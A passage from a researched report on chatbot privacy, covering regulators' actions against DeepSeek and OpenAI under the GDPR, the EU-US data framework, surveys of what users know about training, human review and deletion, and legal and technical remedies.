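The transfer rules are harder to apply to DeepSeek because it has no European company that sends data abroad, and users send their messages to China themselves. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board set three conditions for a transfer: the sender must be subject to the GDPR, it must pass the data to a separate company, and that company must be outside the EEA. The Board's first example is a woman in Italy who types her address into a foreign online shop to order a dress. The transfer rules don't apply because she is a customer, not a company exporting data. Christakis argues that the same is true of someone who types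 a message into DeepSeek's app.

Because OpenAI opened a company in Dublin, it has to justify sending data to California. DeepSeek has no company in the EU, so it may escape the transfer rules for its main flow of data. The rest of the GDPR still applies to DeepSeek, which needs a legal basis for using the data, must explain what it does with it and must keep it secure. It also needs a representative in the EU, and appointed one only in late May 2025, after pressure from the Greek data protection authority.

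In its February 2025 policy, DeepSeek told Europeans that storing their data in China might be either "a direct provision" of that data or a transfer.

Christakis seems right about the message itself. But if DeepSeek passes the conversation to a separate Chinese company to store or analyse, all three conditions are met: DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR, it has passed the data on, and the recipient is outside the EEA. A regulator could therefore still bring a transfer case, provided it could show which companies receive the data.

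### Italy's block

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy, as did the app for people who had already registered.

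On 30 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) calls the ban a "definitive" limitation with immediate effect and allows for further measures once the investigation ends. The Garante objected that the privacy policy was only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of data. It also treated storage in China as a breach of Article 32 of the GDPR, on security. Christakis and Raj consider this objection more precise than an argument about data transfers.

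The ban was still in force at the end of January 2026. DeepSeek has since settled a separate case with Italy's competition regulator by promising clearer warnings about false answers, according to Mondaq, but that case did not concern where it stores chats.

Italy had also blocked ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, in March 2023 over missing information, an unclear legal basis for training and weak age checks. OpenAI made changes, and the authority lifted the block within weeks. DeepSeek's block lasted much longer, mainly because the company first denied that the law applied and then, in Christakis's account, took no meaningful steps to address the storage of European data in China.

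### South Korea's suspension and findings

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It launched there on 15 January 2025, and the Personal Information Protection Commission sent it questions on 31 January. On 15 February DeepSeek removed its app from Korean app stores at the regulator's request, though people who already had it could keep using it.

The Commission published its findings on 24 April. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States during its first month in South Korea, without getting users' consent or mentioning the transfers in its policy. One recipient, ByteDance's subsidiary Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices and networks. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve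 security and the user interface. The Commission concluded that neither purpose required the prompts, which DeepSeek had stopped sending on 10 April.

This is the best evidence about what happens to DeepSeek chats after they arrive, because a regulator questioned the company instead of relying on its policy. It also makes the policy a less reliable source. In the early version, DeepSeek said it collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms", but it told the Commission that it had never done so and had written that passage before deciding what to collect. The policy also omitted a type of data that the company did collect.

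The Commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts held by Volcano, establish a proper legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its policy in Korean. In March, DeepSeek had already added a way to opt out of training. Its app returned to the stores on 28 April, ten weeks after leaving. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial.

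The service has been available since then, and the Commission planned to inspect it at least twice a year. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* records that the Commission presented its findings again in November 2025, during a competition for good administrative practice. The Commission therefore presumably regards the case as a success. Korean users now get better information and more control, but their conversations still go to China.

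Christakis attributes the difference between Korea and Europe partly to the Commission's reputation. The Commission had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, which is a serious threat to a company that has spent millions on a model.

### Berlin's attempt to remove the app

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The commissioner used Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform about illegal material.

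Kamp argued that DeepSeek was breaking Article 46 of the GDPR, which covers data transfers. The EU has made no adequacy decision for China, and DeepSeek hadn't convinced her office that data sent there had equivalent protection.

The tactic was clever because a fine might have been impossible to collect from DeepSeek, which had no establishment in the EU, whereas Apple and Google have a lot to lose in Germany. But an Article 16 notice only obliges a platform to consider the complaint. Both companies declined to remove the app, and it was still in their German app stores in January 2026.

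Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticises the approach for making app stores judge complicated privacy disputes, and warns that an app could become "illegal" in one country and remain acceptable in another. The criticism is fair, particularly since experts disagree about whether a transfer even takes place. It would have been safer to obtain a binding decision against DeepSeek first and then take it to the app stores.

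### The fragile agreement with the United States

Sending Europeans' chats to the United States raises legal problems. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier frameworks for such transfers, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because American surveillance didn't meet European standards, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). To answer the EU court's objections, the Biden administration created a Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from Europeans about US intelligence agencies. The European Commission then adopted the current framework in 2023.

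Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new framework. He argued that the review court wasn't independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected the whole challenge on 3 September 2025. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, it held that bulk collection doesn't need prior approval if a court can review it afterwards, and that the review court can do so.

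Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 in Case C-703/25 P (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, and the framework remains valid in the meantime.

However, it has weakened since the judgment. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework, and EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC. The European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission in July to review the framework.

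US and EU officials say little has changed. Alex Greenstein, who runs the scheme at the US Department of Commerce, said in November that the FTC still can and must enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

Klingvall's distinction holds for the FTC but not for the reasoning behind the ruling. noyb points out that the review court is also part of the executive branch, and that only an executive order, which the president can change, makes it independent. If the Court of Justice agrees, the problem extends to surveillance. But noyb's claim that the framework "has just collapsed" is legally wrong, because companies can use it until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it.

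Latombe's appeal may not settle this question, because EU courts normally judge a decision on the facts when it was adopted, in this case 2023. Schrems, who brought the cases that ended both earlier frameworks, was drafting a new challenge based on the American ruling but had not filed it by mid-November. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) had already described the framework as vulnerable to political shifts in Washington.

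If the framework were invalidated, OpenAI could try to send data to the United States under standard contractual clauses instead. That might not work for long, because the clauses require the company to assess the same American surveillance laws. Meta tried this after the Court struck down Privacy Shield. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined it €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending Facebook data to the United States, two months before the current framework gave it a new legal basis for those transfers.

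### Whether European storage settles the matter

Since February 2025, OpenAI has let some business customers store their chats in Europe, but its consumer policy still provides for processing in the United States and elsewhere. European storage lets European regulators inspect the servers and means that fewer copies cross borders. An app that runs DeepSeek's model in Frankfurt also keeps the chat out of China.

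American authorities can demand data stored in Europe if a provider under US jurisdiction controls it. Microsoft once refused to give US investigators emails that it stored in Dublin, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. In 2018, before the Court could decide, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires these providers to comply with valid orders for data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked a Microsoft executive, under oath, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

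European law can hinder such orders but doesn't reliably stop them. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order has no force of its own unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company can use this to resist an order, but it may then have to break either European law or the law of the country that issued the order. Chats can also leave Europe when American staff open them. If OpenAI's American company opened a chat that its Irish company stored in Frankfurt, that would count as a transfer.

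OpenAI's figures on police requests show that ordinary criminal orders affect few people, so European storage by an American company is a modest improvement for most users. A hosted chat would be largely beyond the reach of American orders only if both the chatbot company and its host were outside US control, or if the provider could not read the chat.

### Whether hosting in China is different in kind

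Kamp makes the strongest case against Chinese hosting in the Berlin press release, arguing that Chinese authorities have "extensive access rights" to data held by Chinese companies and that users have no enforceable rights or effective legal remedies in China like those the EU guarantees. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 supports the first point because it requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Christakis adds that DeepSeek hasn't been open about possible access by the authorities.

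Fortune (2025) reported in February that security researchers had linked code in DeepSeek's login page to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company barred from operating in the United States. The code could have sent China Mobile some login information, but this doesn't show that the government read any chats.

The best reply is that America has extensive powers too. The Court of Justice struck down two agreements with the United States because it found American surveillance excessive and the remedies inadequate. South Korea's regulator, which had investigated DeepSeek in detail, noted that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. The regulator objected that DeepSeek had neither told users about the transfers nor obtained their permission, a fault that any company could commit and correct.

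The regulators have published no evidence that Chinese authorities have obtained DeepSeek conversations. According to Wccftech, China's foreign ministry says it has never asked AI companies to collect or store data illegally and never will. That promise does not cover demands made under the intelligence law, which would be legal in China.

The American and Chinese governments can both compel companies to hand over foreigners' data, and both do some of this in secret. Their powers of access seem to differ in degree, but the remedies differ far more. OpenAI publishes the number of requests it receives, a judge has to approve a warrant for the content of chats, and American companies sometimes fight the government in court. Europeans can complain to the review court, though it has weaknesses, and two successful cases in Luxembourg forced the United States to change its rules. Kamp's office found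 nothing comparable for DeepSeek's users.

How much this matters depends on the user. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to care that someone in Lyon asked about headaches. A Uyghur exile, or a journalist with sources in China, could endanger other people by typing their names into DeepSeek's app, and would have no way to find out whether anyone had read the conversation. Someone who criticises American policy and plans to travel to the United States may reasonably worry more about ChatGPT than about DeepSeek.

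## Which risks users recognise and which they miss

Most chatbot users have heard that companies train their models on conversations. In the most detailed British survey, fewer than half had heard that staff may read chats or that the authorities can use them as evidence, and most expected a deleted chat to disappear much sooner than it does. The surveys below didn't measure whether people know about trackers, outside hosts or data sent abroad.

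The number of people affected is growing quickly. About half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

### Sensitive, but shared anyway

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, recruited online, most of whom used it at least weekly. They rated the sensitivity of 14 kinds of personal information, and 82% rated chatbot conversations "sensitive" or "highly sensitive". That put chats above emails and social media posts, below phone calls and text messages, and about level with browsing history.

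Yet 47% of the same people said they had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice. About 35% had discussed their finances with it, 27% had used it for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance.

Tran and colleagues call this a "stark disconnect". The two shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of the sample must have both rated chats as sensitive and discussed health. People also share sensitive information with their doctors, so this is less contradictory than it sounds. The participants' doubts about confidentiality are better evidence of a problem. Their agreement that their chats would stay private averaged only 40 on a scale from 0 to 100.

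The study also included an experiment. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody obtained their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how worrying each one was. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, in which country, for what purpose and whether anyone had asked the user first.

The researchers expected people to mind an insurance company more than a hospital, and China more than the United States, but found no detectable difference in either case. The purpose didn't matter either, even when it was advertising. Only consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details affected the ratings.

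These effects were small. Asking users for consent in advance, rather than collecting their chats without telling them, raised a scenario's appropriateness score by about four points out of 100. The other two safeguards each added one or two points. Even with all three, a scenario in which an American hospital received the chats to improve AI scored only about 41. Participants cared about consent, but on average they still disliked the idea of anyone receiving their chats.

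The finding on countries needs some caution, because people who read 30 nearly identical paragraphs may stop noticing details such as a country's name. The published appropriateness figures for China and the EU also repeat those for two of the recipients, which looks like a copying error. But the separate figures for concern show no difference between countries either, so the conclusion probably holds for this sample.

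### What British users had heard of

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 British adults who used a chatbot at least monthly, asking about the risks one by one. They recruited participants through the research platform Prolific and didn't mention privacy in the invitation, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. One of the five authors works at Google.

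Participants read ten scenarios. For each, they said whether they had heard of it before, whether they thought it was possible and how much it concerned them. Seven of the ten bear most directly on the risks in earlier sections:

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Thought it possible | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 76% | 99% | 9% |
| A cyberattack exposes chats and names | 52% | 94% | 63% |
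| The authorities use a chat as evidence | 46% | 93% | 29% |
| The company's staff read chats | 40% | 91% | 25% |
| Advertisers buy insights from chats about an illness | 39% | 92% | 52% |
| A browser extension leaks prompts | 25% | 89% | 45% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions based on chats about money | 20% | 80% | 59% |

People were least worried about the practice they were most familiar with. They worried much more about commercial uses of their health and financial details than about staff or the police reading their chats.

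Two of these scenarios go beyond what providers are known to do. OpenAI says it doesn't sell conversations to advertisers, and there is no public evidence that credit agencies buy predictions from chatbot companies. People who hadn't heard of these scenarios were therefore not necessarily unaware of a real practice. However, staff were already reading conversations, and six in ten people hadn't heard of this.

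Concern about staff may have been low because the scenario mentioned only staff at the company that develops the chatbot. People may have imagined an employee looking at a few chats to fix a fault, which is less troubling than the hundreds of contractors in Project Lily.

### What users think the buttons do

Malki and colleagues also showed participants a mock-up of a chatbot's settings and asked what each control would do. Of the participants, 54% correctly said that opting out would stop future training but would not remove what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from them. The remaining 10% believed that the company would keep training on their data anyway.

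Respondents understood deletion less well. When asked how soon a deleted chat history would be permanently gone, 76% said immediately and another 12% said within days, but it can take a month or more. About 43% also expected the model to lose within days what it had learned from the deleted chats, which no major chatbot can do.

Most of these mistakes lead users to overestimate what the controls do. The most common precaution was deletion, which 31% of participants used. Someone who deletes a conversation about an illness may feel safe enough to write more freely in the next one.

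Only 7% had opted out of training, and only 29% knew that they could. Among those who knew, at least three-quarters hadn't done it.

### Why estimates of awareness differ

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, found much lower awareness of training on user data. In June and July 2024 they screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 British adults and then surveyed 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Only 36% knew that companies could train on their data, and 14% knew that they could opt out.

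DuckDuckGo's June *Survey* (2026) found that 53% of respondents didn't know or weren't sure that chatbot companies train on conversations. The sample was nearly 2,000 American adults, according to 9to5Mac, and it included people who don't use AI.

The wording probably explains much of the gap between 36% and 76%. In a pilot, Malki and colleagues found that some people didn't understand what training meant, so they put a simple definition at the start of the survey. They then asked whether participants had heard of a company using chats to train and improve its models. People could answer yes with only a vague idea of what that involves, and the researchers suspect many did. Awareness may also have grown between surveys. The safest conclusion is that most users recognise the idea of training when someone describes it, but many fewer could say it happens to their own chats.

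Awareness of legal access varies in the same way. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 25% knew that the government can subpoena chats, compared with the 46% of British users who had heard of the authorities using them as evidence. The two countries have different laws, and "subpoena" is a harder word than "evidence".

DuckDuckGo asked people about six facts on chatbot privacy, including that employees can review conversations and that employers can access work accounts. PPC Land reports that 43% of respondents knew none of the six. About a third of active AI users knew none.

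DuckDuckGo ran this survey itself, and it benefits if people feel uninformed about rival chatbots because its own, Duck.ai, competes on privacy. *Duck.ai now lets you share chats, privately and on your terms* (Kaiser, 2026) promoted a new Duck.ai feature in October. The survey's figures are still plausible because they fall within or close to the range that the academic surveys found.

### A statistic to avoid

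Writers have credited two different studies with the finding that 76% of users lack a basic understanding of chatbot privacy risks. One is the survey by Malki and colleagues, but its 76% is the share of respondents who had heard of training, which is almost the opposite.

The claim comes from the abstract of *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which studied 41 students, staff and alumni in computer science circles at Queen Mary University of London. The paper's detailed results don't support the claim. Given a list of three privacy risks, 95% of participants said they were aware of at least one. The 76% figure matches a different result, the share who took fewer than two kinds of precaution when talking to chatbots.

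A second figure in the abstract has the same problem. The abstract says 27% didn't understand how providers handle data, but in the results 27% is the share who mentioned that chatbots store and use data. Neither figure is good evidence of how ignorant chatbot users are.

### Recognition, risk by risk

The table gives the best available figure for each risk. Most come from one survey of 211 people, so a difference of a few points means little.

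| Risk | Share who recognise it | How to read the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 76% (Malki and colleagues); 47% (DuckDuckGo); 36% (Grosse and Ebert) | Depends heavily on the wording; only 14% to 29% knew of the opt-out |
| Human review | 40% (Malki and colleagues) | Predates the reports on Project Lily |
| Retention after deletion | 12% (Malki and colleagues) | The share who expected deletion to take weeks or longer, or never to happen |
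| Advertising | 39% (Malki and colleagues) | Describes the sale of health insights, not ads as ChatGPT now shows them |
| Inference | 20% (Malki and colleagues); 34% (Ive and colleagues) | The first concerns credit scores; the second is the share of 41 people who knew of both identification by writing style and personality profiling |
| Trackers | Not measured in these surveys | The nearest figure is the 25% who had heard of leaky browser extensions |
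| Hosting by others | Not measured in these surveys | Interviews only |
| Transfers abroad | Not measured in these surveys | Tran and colleagues tested whether the country mattered to people, not whether they knew where their chats went |
| Legal disclosure | 46% (Malki and colleagues); 25% (DuckDuckGo) | Different countries and wording |

The closest study on hosting and outside companies is *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), which interviewed 21 Americans about how they picture the system behind a chatbot. Interviews can reveal kinds of misunderstanding, but 21 people are too few to show how common each is.

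Few users probably recognise the risk from trackers. They can see a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", and a court case may reach the news, but nothing on the screen shows that a page has sent its title to Meta or which company owns the servers. This is a guess that a survey could test cheaply.

### What people do while they type

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed people using a chatbot rather than relying on what they said about themselves, as surveys do. Between March and June 2025, they gave ten computer science students at an American university a copy of ChatGPT's interface and everyday tasks, such as summarising emails and finding a rule in a housing contract. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers. The students thought aloud as they worked, and the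 researchers didn't tell them that the study was about privacy.

In the first session, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. One left out a few at first, then stopped making the effort. The tenth barely used the chatbot. Nobody opened the privacy settings, which were in the same place as in the real product.

In a second session a few days later, the researchers added a panel that stopped any message containing certain personal details before it was sent. It listed the details and offered to replace each one with a label, a false value or, in some cases, something vaguer. It also had shortcuts to the settings for training and memory. Eight of the nine students who tried to send a sensitive document used the panel to hide at least some of the details. Five used at least one of the settings.

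The panel didn't flag bank account numbers or insurance IDs, and only one student looked for details it had missed. Four others noticed or suspected missed details but did nothing about them. One student said they planned to opt out of training, but left it on after reading a description modelled on ChatGPT's own.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), a second paper on the same ten students, reports what the students wrote before and after these sessions. At least a week before the first session, all ten wrote that users can protect themselves by leaving out sensitive information, but most then pasted it in.

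At least a week after the second session, all ten participants could describe ways to mask details, up from three. Only one mentioned opting out of training, down from two, so they seem to have remembered the panel's main tool better than its shortcuts.

This is a very small study. The panel always came in the second session, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. The documents were invented, and although the researchers encouraged students to treat them as real, leaking a fictional tenant's address harms no one. But these students were future software developers who already knew the basic precaution, so the average user is unlikely to do much better.

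### Why people confide in chatbots

One reason is that people reveal more in a conversation than on a form. Ive and colleagues used a chatbot and an online questionnaire to ask participants similar questions about a pet, a graduation or a morning routine. Answers to the chatbot averaged 396 characters, compared with 254 on the questionnaire, and scored higher for how much information they revealed. The chatbot was primitive by current standards and sometimes changed the subject awkwardly. A modern chatbot's sympathetic replies and sensible follow-up questions could well lead people to reveal more.

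*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found something similar among women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. They said that the interaction, a feeling of intimacy and the personalised replies led them to disclose more. Some also valued the lack of judgement.

DuckDuckGo found that a third of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from other people. The figure was 43% among parents who use AI and 25% among users with no children at home, according to 9to5Mac. One of the American students wrote of sharing "insecurities and fears" with ChatGPT that would be hard to tell even a close friend, partly because no human was listening. Such a user might feel particularly betrayed to learn about human review.

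The benefit of sharing personal details is also immediate, while any harm is uncertain and may come years later. If the woman in Lyon leaves out how long her headaches have lasted and what medicines she takes, she gets a worse answer within seconds. Six of the British participants said that removing personal details had made the replies less relevant. The American students tended to keep a detail if they thought the chatbot needed it.

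People are selective about what they share. If the information was relevant to their task, only 21% of the British participants were completely unwilling to share their medical history, but 93% refused to share bank details. This may be because people find it easier to imagine how a thief could use an account number than how anyone could use a description of their symptoms.

Finally, some people have given up on protecting their privacy. Fourteen of the British participants were cynical about the companies or distrusted them. One of them thought that avoiding chatbots wouldn't help, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". Distrust made some participants more careful, but others concluded that their information was already everywhere, so one more disclosure would make no difference. In DuckDuckGo's survey, roughly 40% of respondents said they completely distrusted technology companies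 and nearly half had no faith in the federal authorities, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026).

### The privacy paradox

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the pattern in which people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it. A common explanation is that people weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks and decide to share. On this view, behaviour shows what people really value, and a user who tells ChatGPT about an illness has accepted the privacy risk in return for the benefits.

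The usual reply is that people can't weigh risks they don't know about. Malki and colleagues add that resignation can look like indifference. A participant in their survey complained that "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for". In a survey of 1,500 people by F-Secure (2026), a company that sells security products, a young British man wanted to know "exactly what is being saved, who can see it".

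The evidence supports the reply on several points. Someone who deletes a chat, believing that it vanishes at once, is acting consistently with their concern but is mistaken about what deletion does.

The opt-out rate was low because few people minded. Only 7% of the British participants had opted out of training, and only 9% were quite or very concerned about it.

Respondents might have been more concerned about training if they had understood it better. When another scenario described the same practice but explained that information can remain in a model after the company deletes the original, the share who were quite or very concerned rose to 30%. DuckDuckGo found that 58% of people were uncomfortable with training once they knew about it, but its survey had just listed several privacy problems, which made that answer likely.

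However, knowing about the risks is not enough to make users protect themselves. The American students knew that they should leave sensitive information out but still pasted it in, because they were concentrating on the task. One said that he wouldn't normally bother to hide personal details but did so because the panel made it easy. Ive and colleagues likewise found that people with expertise in privacy often forgot to protect themselves. That is weaker evidence, because the researchers had promised to keep the conversations on their own machines and anonymise them, so participants could reasonably be less careful.

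Missing facts, inattention and the effort of protecting privacy together seem to explain users' behaviour better than hypocrisy or ignorance alone. A user may not know that people may review chats, may know that chats may be used for training but not care, and may care about a medical record but forget that it is in the document they just uploaded.

This makes it hard to treat users' silence as agreement. A company that trains by default relies on those who object to find the opt-out switch. If only 14% to 29% of users know the switch exists, the others' not using it is very weak evidence of what they want.

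### Whom the studies leave out

As far as the researchers report, all the participants in these studies lived in the United States or Britain. People elsewhere in Europe, such as the woman in Lyon, may know more about their rights under the GDPR, or may simply assume that the law protects them. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that most research on how people understand modern chatbots consists of small interview studies or surveys of one country.

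Several samples also came from websites where people sign up to answer surveys, and these people are probably more comfortable online than the average user. Tran and colleagues' participants had an average age of 36, and a larger share of them were men, graduates and Democrats than in the country as a whole. These samples may overstate how much the public knows.

People's accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable too. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 24% said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy, but the researchers cite another British study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked the link to one. More than a third of the leisure users in Grosse and Ebert's study said they never entered sensitive information, but the researchers point out that someone who writes that they have depression and asks what to do may not think of this as sharing sensitive data.

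The surveys are also ageing. Grosse and Ebert finished theirs 19 months before ads appeared in ChatGPT, and even DuckDuckGo's came three months before the reports on Project Lily. An analysis of 2.5 million posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that awareness of privacy rose after security incidents and controversial new features. The share of people who know about human review may therefore be higher now than the 40% in the table.

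Providers have better data on at least one of these questions, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can count how many of their users have turned training off rather than relying on users' memories.

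## Whether law or technical limits can protect users better

So far, legal pressure has changed chatbots more than penalties have. OpenAI let people opt out of training after Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but a court has since annulled the €15 million fine that followed. Technical limits can make a conversation unreadable to the company that processes it, which no fine can do, but they also remove features and make it harder to notice a user in danger.

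| Remedy | What it can stop | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and orders | Unlawful practices, once a regulator acts | Harm done before the decision | Years of investigation and appeals |
| Training only by opt-in | Training on the chats of people who never chose it | Storage, safety reviews, ads, court orders | Less data, from less typical users |
| Sealed Mode, a proposed protected space for sensitive topics | Training, ads and routine reading by staff | Court orders for stored chats; trust in the provider | Nobody has tested it |
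| Sealed hardware, which keeps a server's operator out | Reading by the provider | Copies on the user's phone, flaws in the chips | Fewer features, weaker safety monitoring |
| Removing personal details before sending | Names and numbers reaching the provider | The story itself, and the link to the account | Effort, and sometimes worse answers |
| A model on the user's own device | Collection by a chatbot provider | Anyone who gets into the device | Weaker answers |

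### The Italian fine

On 2 November 2024 Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had started training on personal data without identifying a legal basis, had told the public too little and had no system for checking users' ages. It also faulted the company for not reporting the March 2023 bug that exposed chat titles and not running an information campaign the Garante had ordered. Constantin attributes €9 million of the total to the missing legal basis.

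OpenAI appealed to a court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole order. It found that the Garante had lost the power to rule on the case, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its EU base for data use that crosses borders. OpenAI set up its Irish company four days after the bug. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the fine. The Garante sent the Irish regulator the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered complete.

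The judge held that the Garante should have sent everything, because a case can pass to another regulator until a final decision is made. She relied on a non-binding 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which said that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing violations. She based her ruling partly on that word, reasoning that the problem could also arise with completed violations.

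Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations now. In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take them up. Christakis and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga criticise the ruling in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They doubt that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Their doubt seems well founded for the unreported bug, since the deadline for reporting it passed before the Irish company existed. It is weaker for training, which OpenAI continued afterwards.

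Other companies could copy this sequence by launching without an EU office and opening one in a favourable country before any regulator finishes its work. OpenAI doesn't have to pay the fine unless a higher court restores it. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court.

The Garante's 2023 block still prompted changes at OpenAI. Within weeks, the company published a privacy notice, introduced the training opt-out and added age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations that year. By March 2026, none had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

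### Other cases in Europe

The Garante has also fined smaller companies. In 2025 it fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, an amount too small to matter to a company the size of OpenAI. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists an inadequate privacy notice and weak protection of children among the operator's faults.

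Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which now leads on OpenAI, has often preferred negotiation. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. Individual complaints can also end in a settlement. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns a complaint about OpenAI lodged with the Dutch regulator 19 months earlier. Settlements can help the person who complained, but other companies don't learn from them what the law requires.

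The Data Protection Commission (2026) also opened an inquiry into X in February over sexualised images made with Grok. The inquiry concerns what the chatbot produced about people, not how X handles users' conversations.

### Asking before training

Canadian regulators have examined the choice between opt-in and opt-out more closely. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) gives the conclusions of the federal office and three provincial privacy regulators about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired.

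OpenAI argued that people who used ChatGPT had implicitly consented to training on their chats. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta privacy offices said it should have obtained express consent, because its filters at the time could not reliably keep sensitive details out of the training data. Users also didn't reasonably expect this use, which could include people reading their chats. Quebec's regulator found that the province's law required the training setting to be off by default.

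All four offices nevertheless accepted that training on chats served a legitimate purpose and that its benefits were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk, but a practice that meets those tests can still require permission.

The federal office treated the complaint as conditionally resolved, partly because OpenAI had adopted a better filter and partly because the public now knows more about AI training. The second reason is uncomfortable because a company could make a practice acceptable by continuing it until people had heard of it. In the British surveys, at most 29% of users knew they could opt out. Quebec's regulator left the question of consent unresolved, and the British Columbia and Alberta offices left their cases unresolved because OpenAI had trained on data scraped from the web without consent.

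OpenAI promised to warn signed-out ChatGPT users, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and use them for training. It will also advise them not to share sensitive information. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI had three months from the May report to add the warning. Christakis argues that such warnings can't solve the problem while the product keeps encouraging people to confide.

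King's group wants companies to train only on the chats of people who have opted in. Providers reply that they need real conversations to improve their models, and that most people will never look for a setting that benefits someone else. People who opt in may also differ from other users, so a model trained mainly on enthusiasts' chats might handle a frightened first-time user badly.

The need for so much data is the less convincing part of this case. If one in twenty of ChatGPT's billion users agreed to training on their chats, OpenAI would still have 50 million people's conversations. Anthropic also built a competitive chatbot before it began training on consumer chats by default, though the change suggests it valued the extra data.

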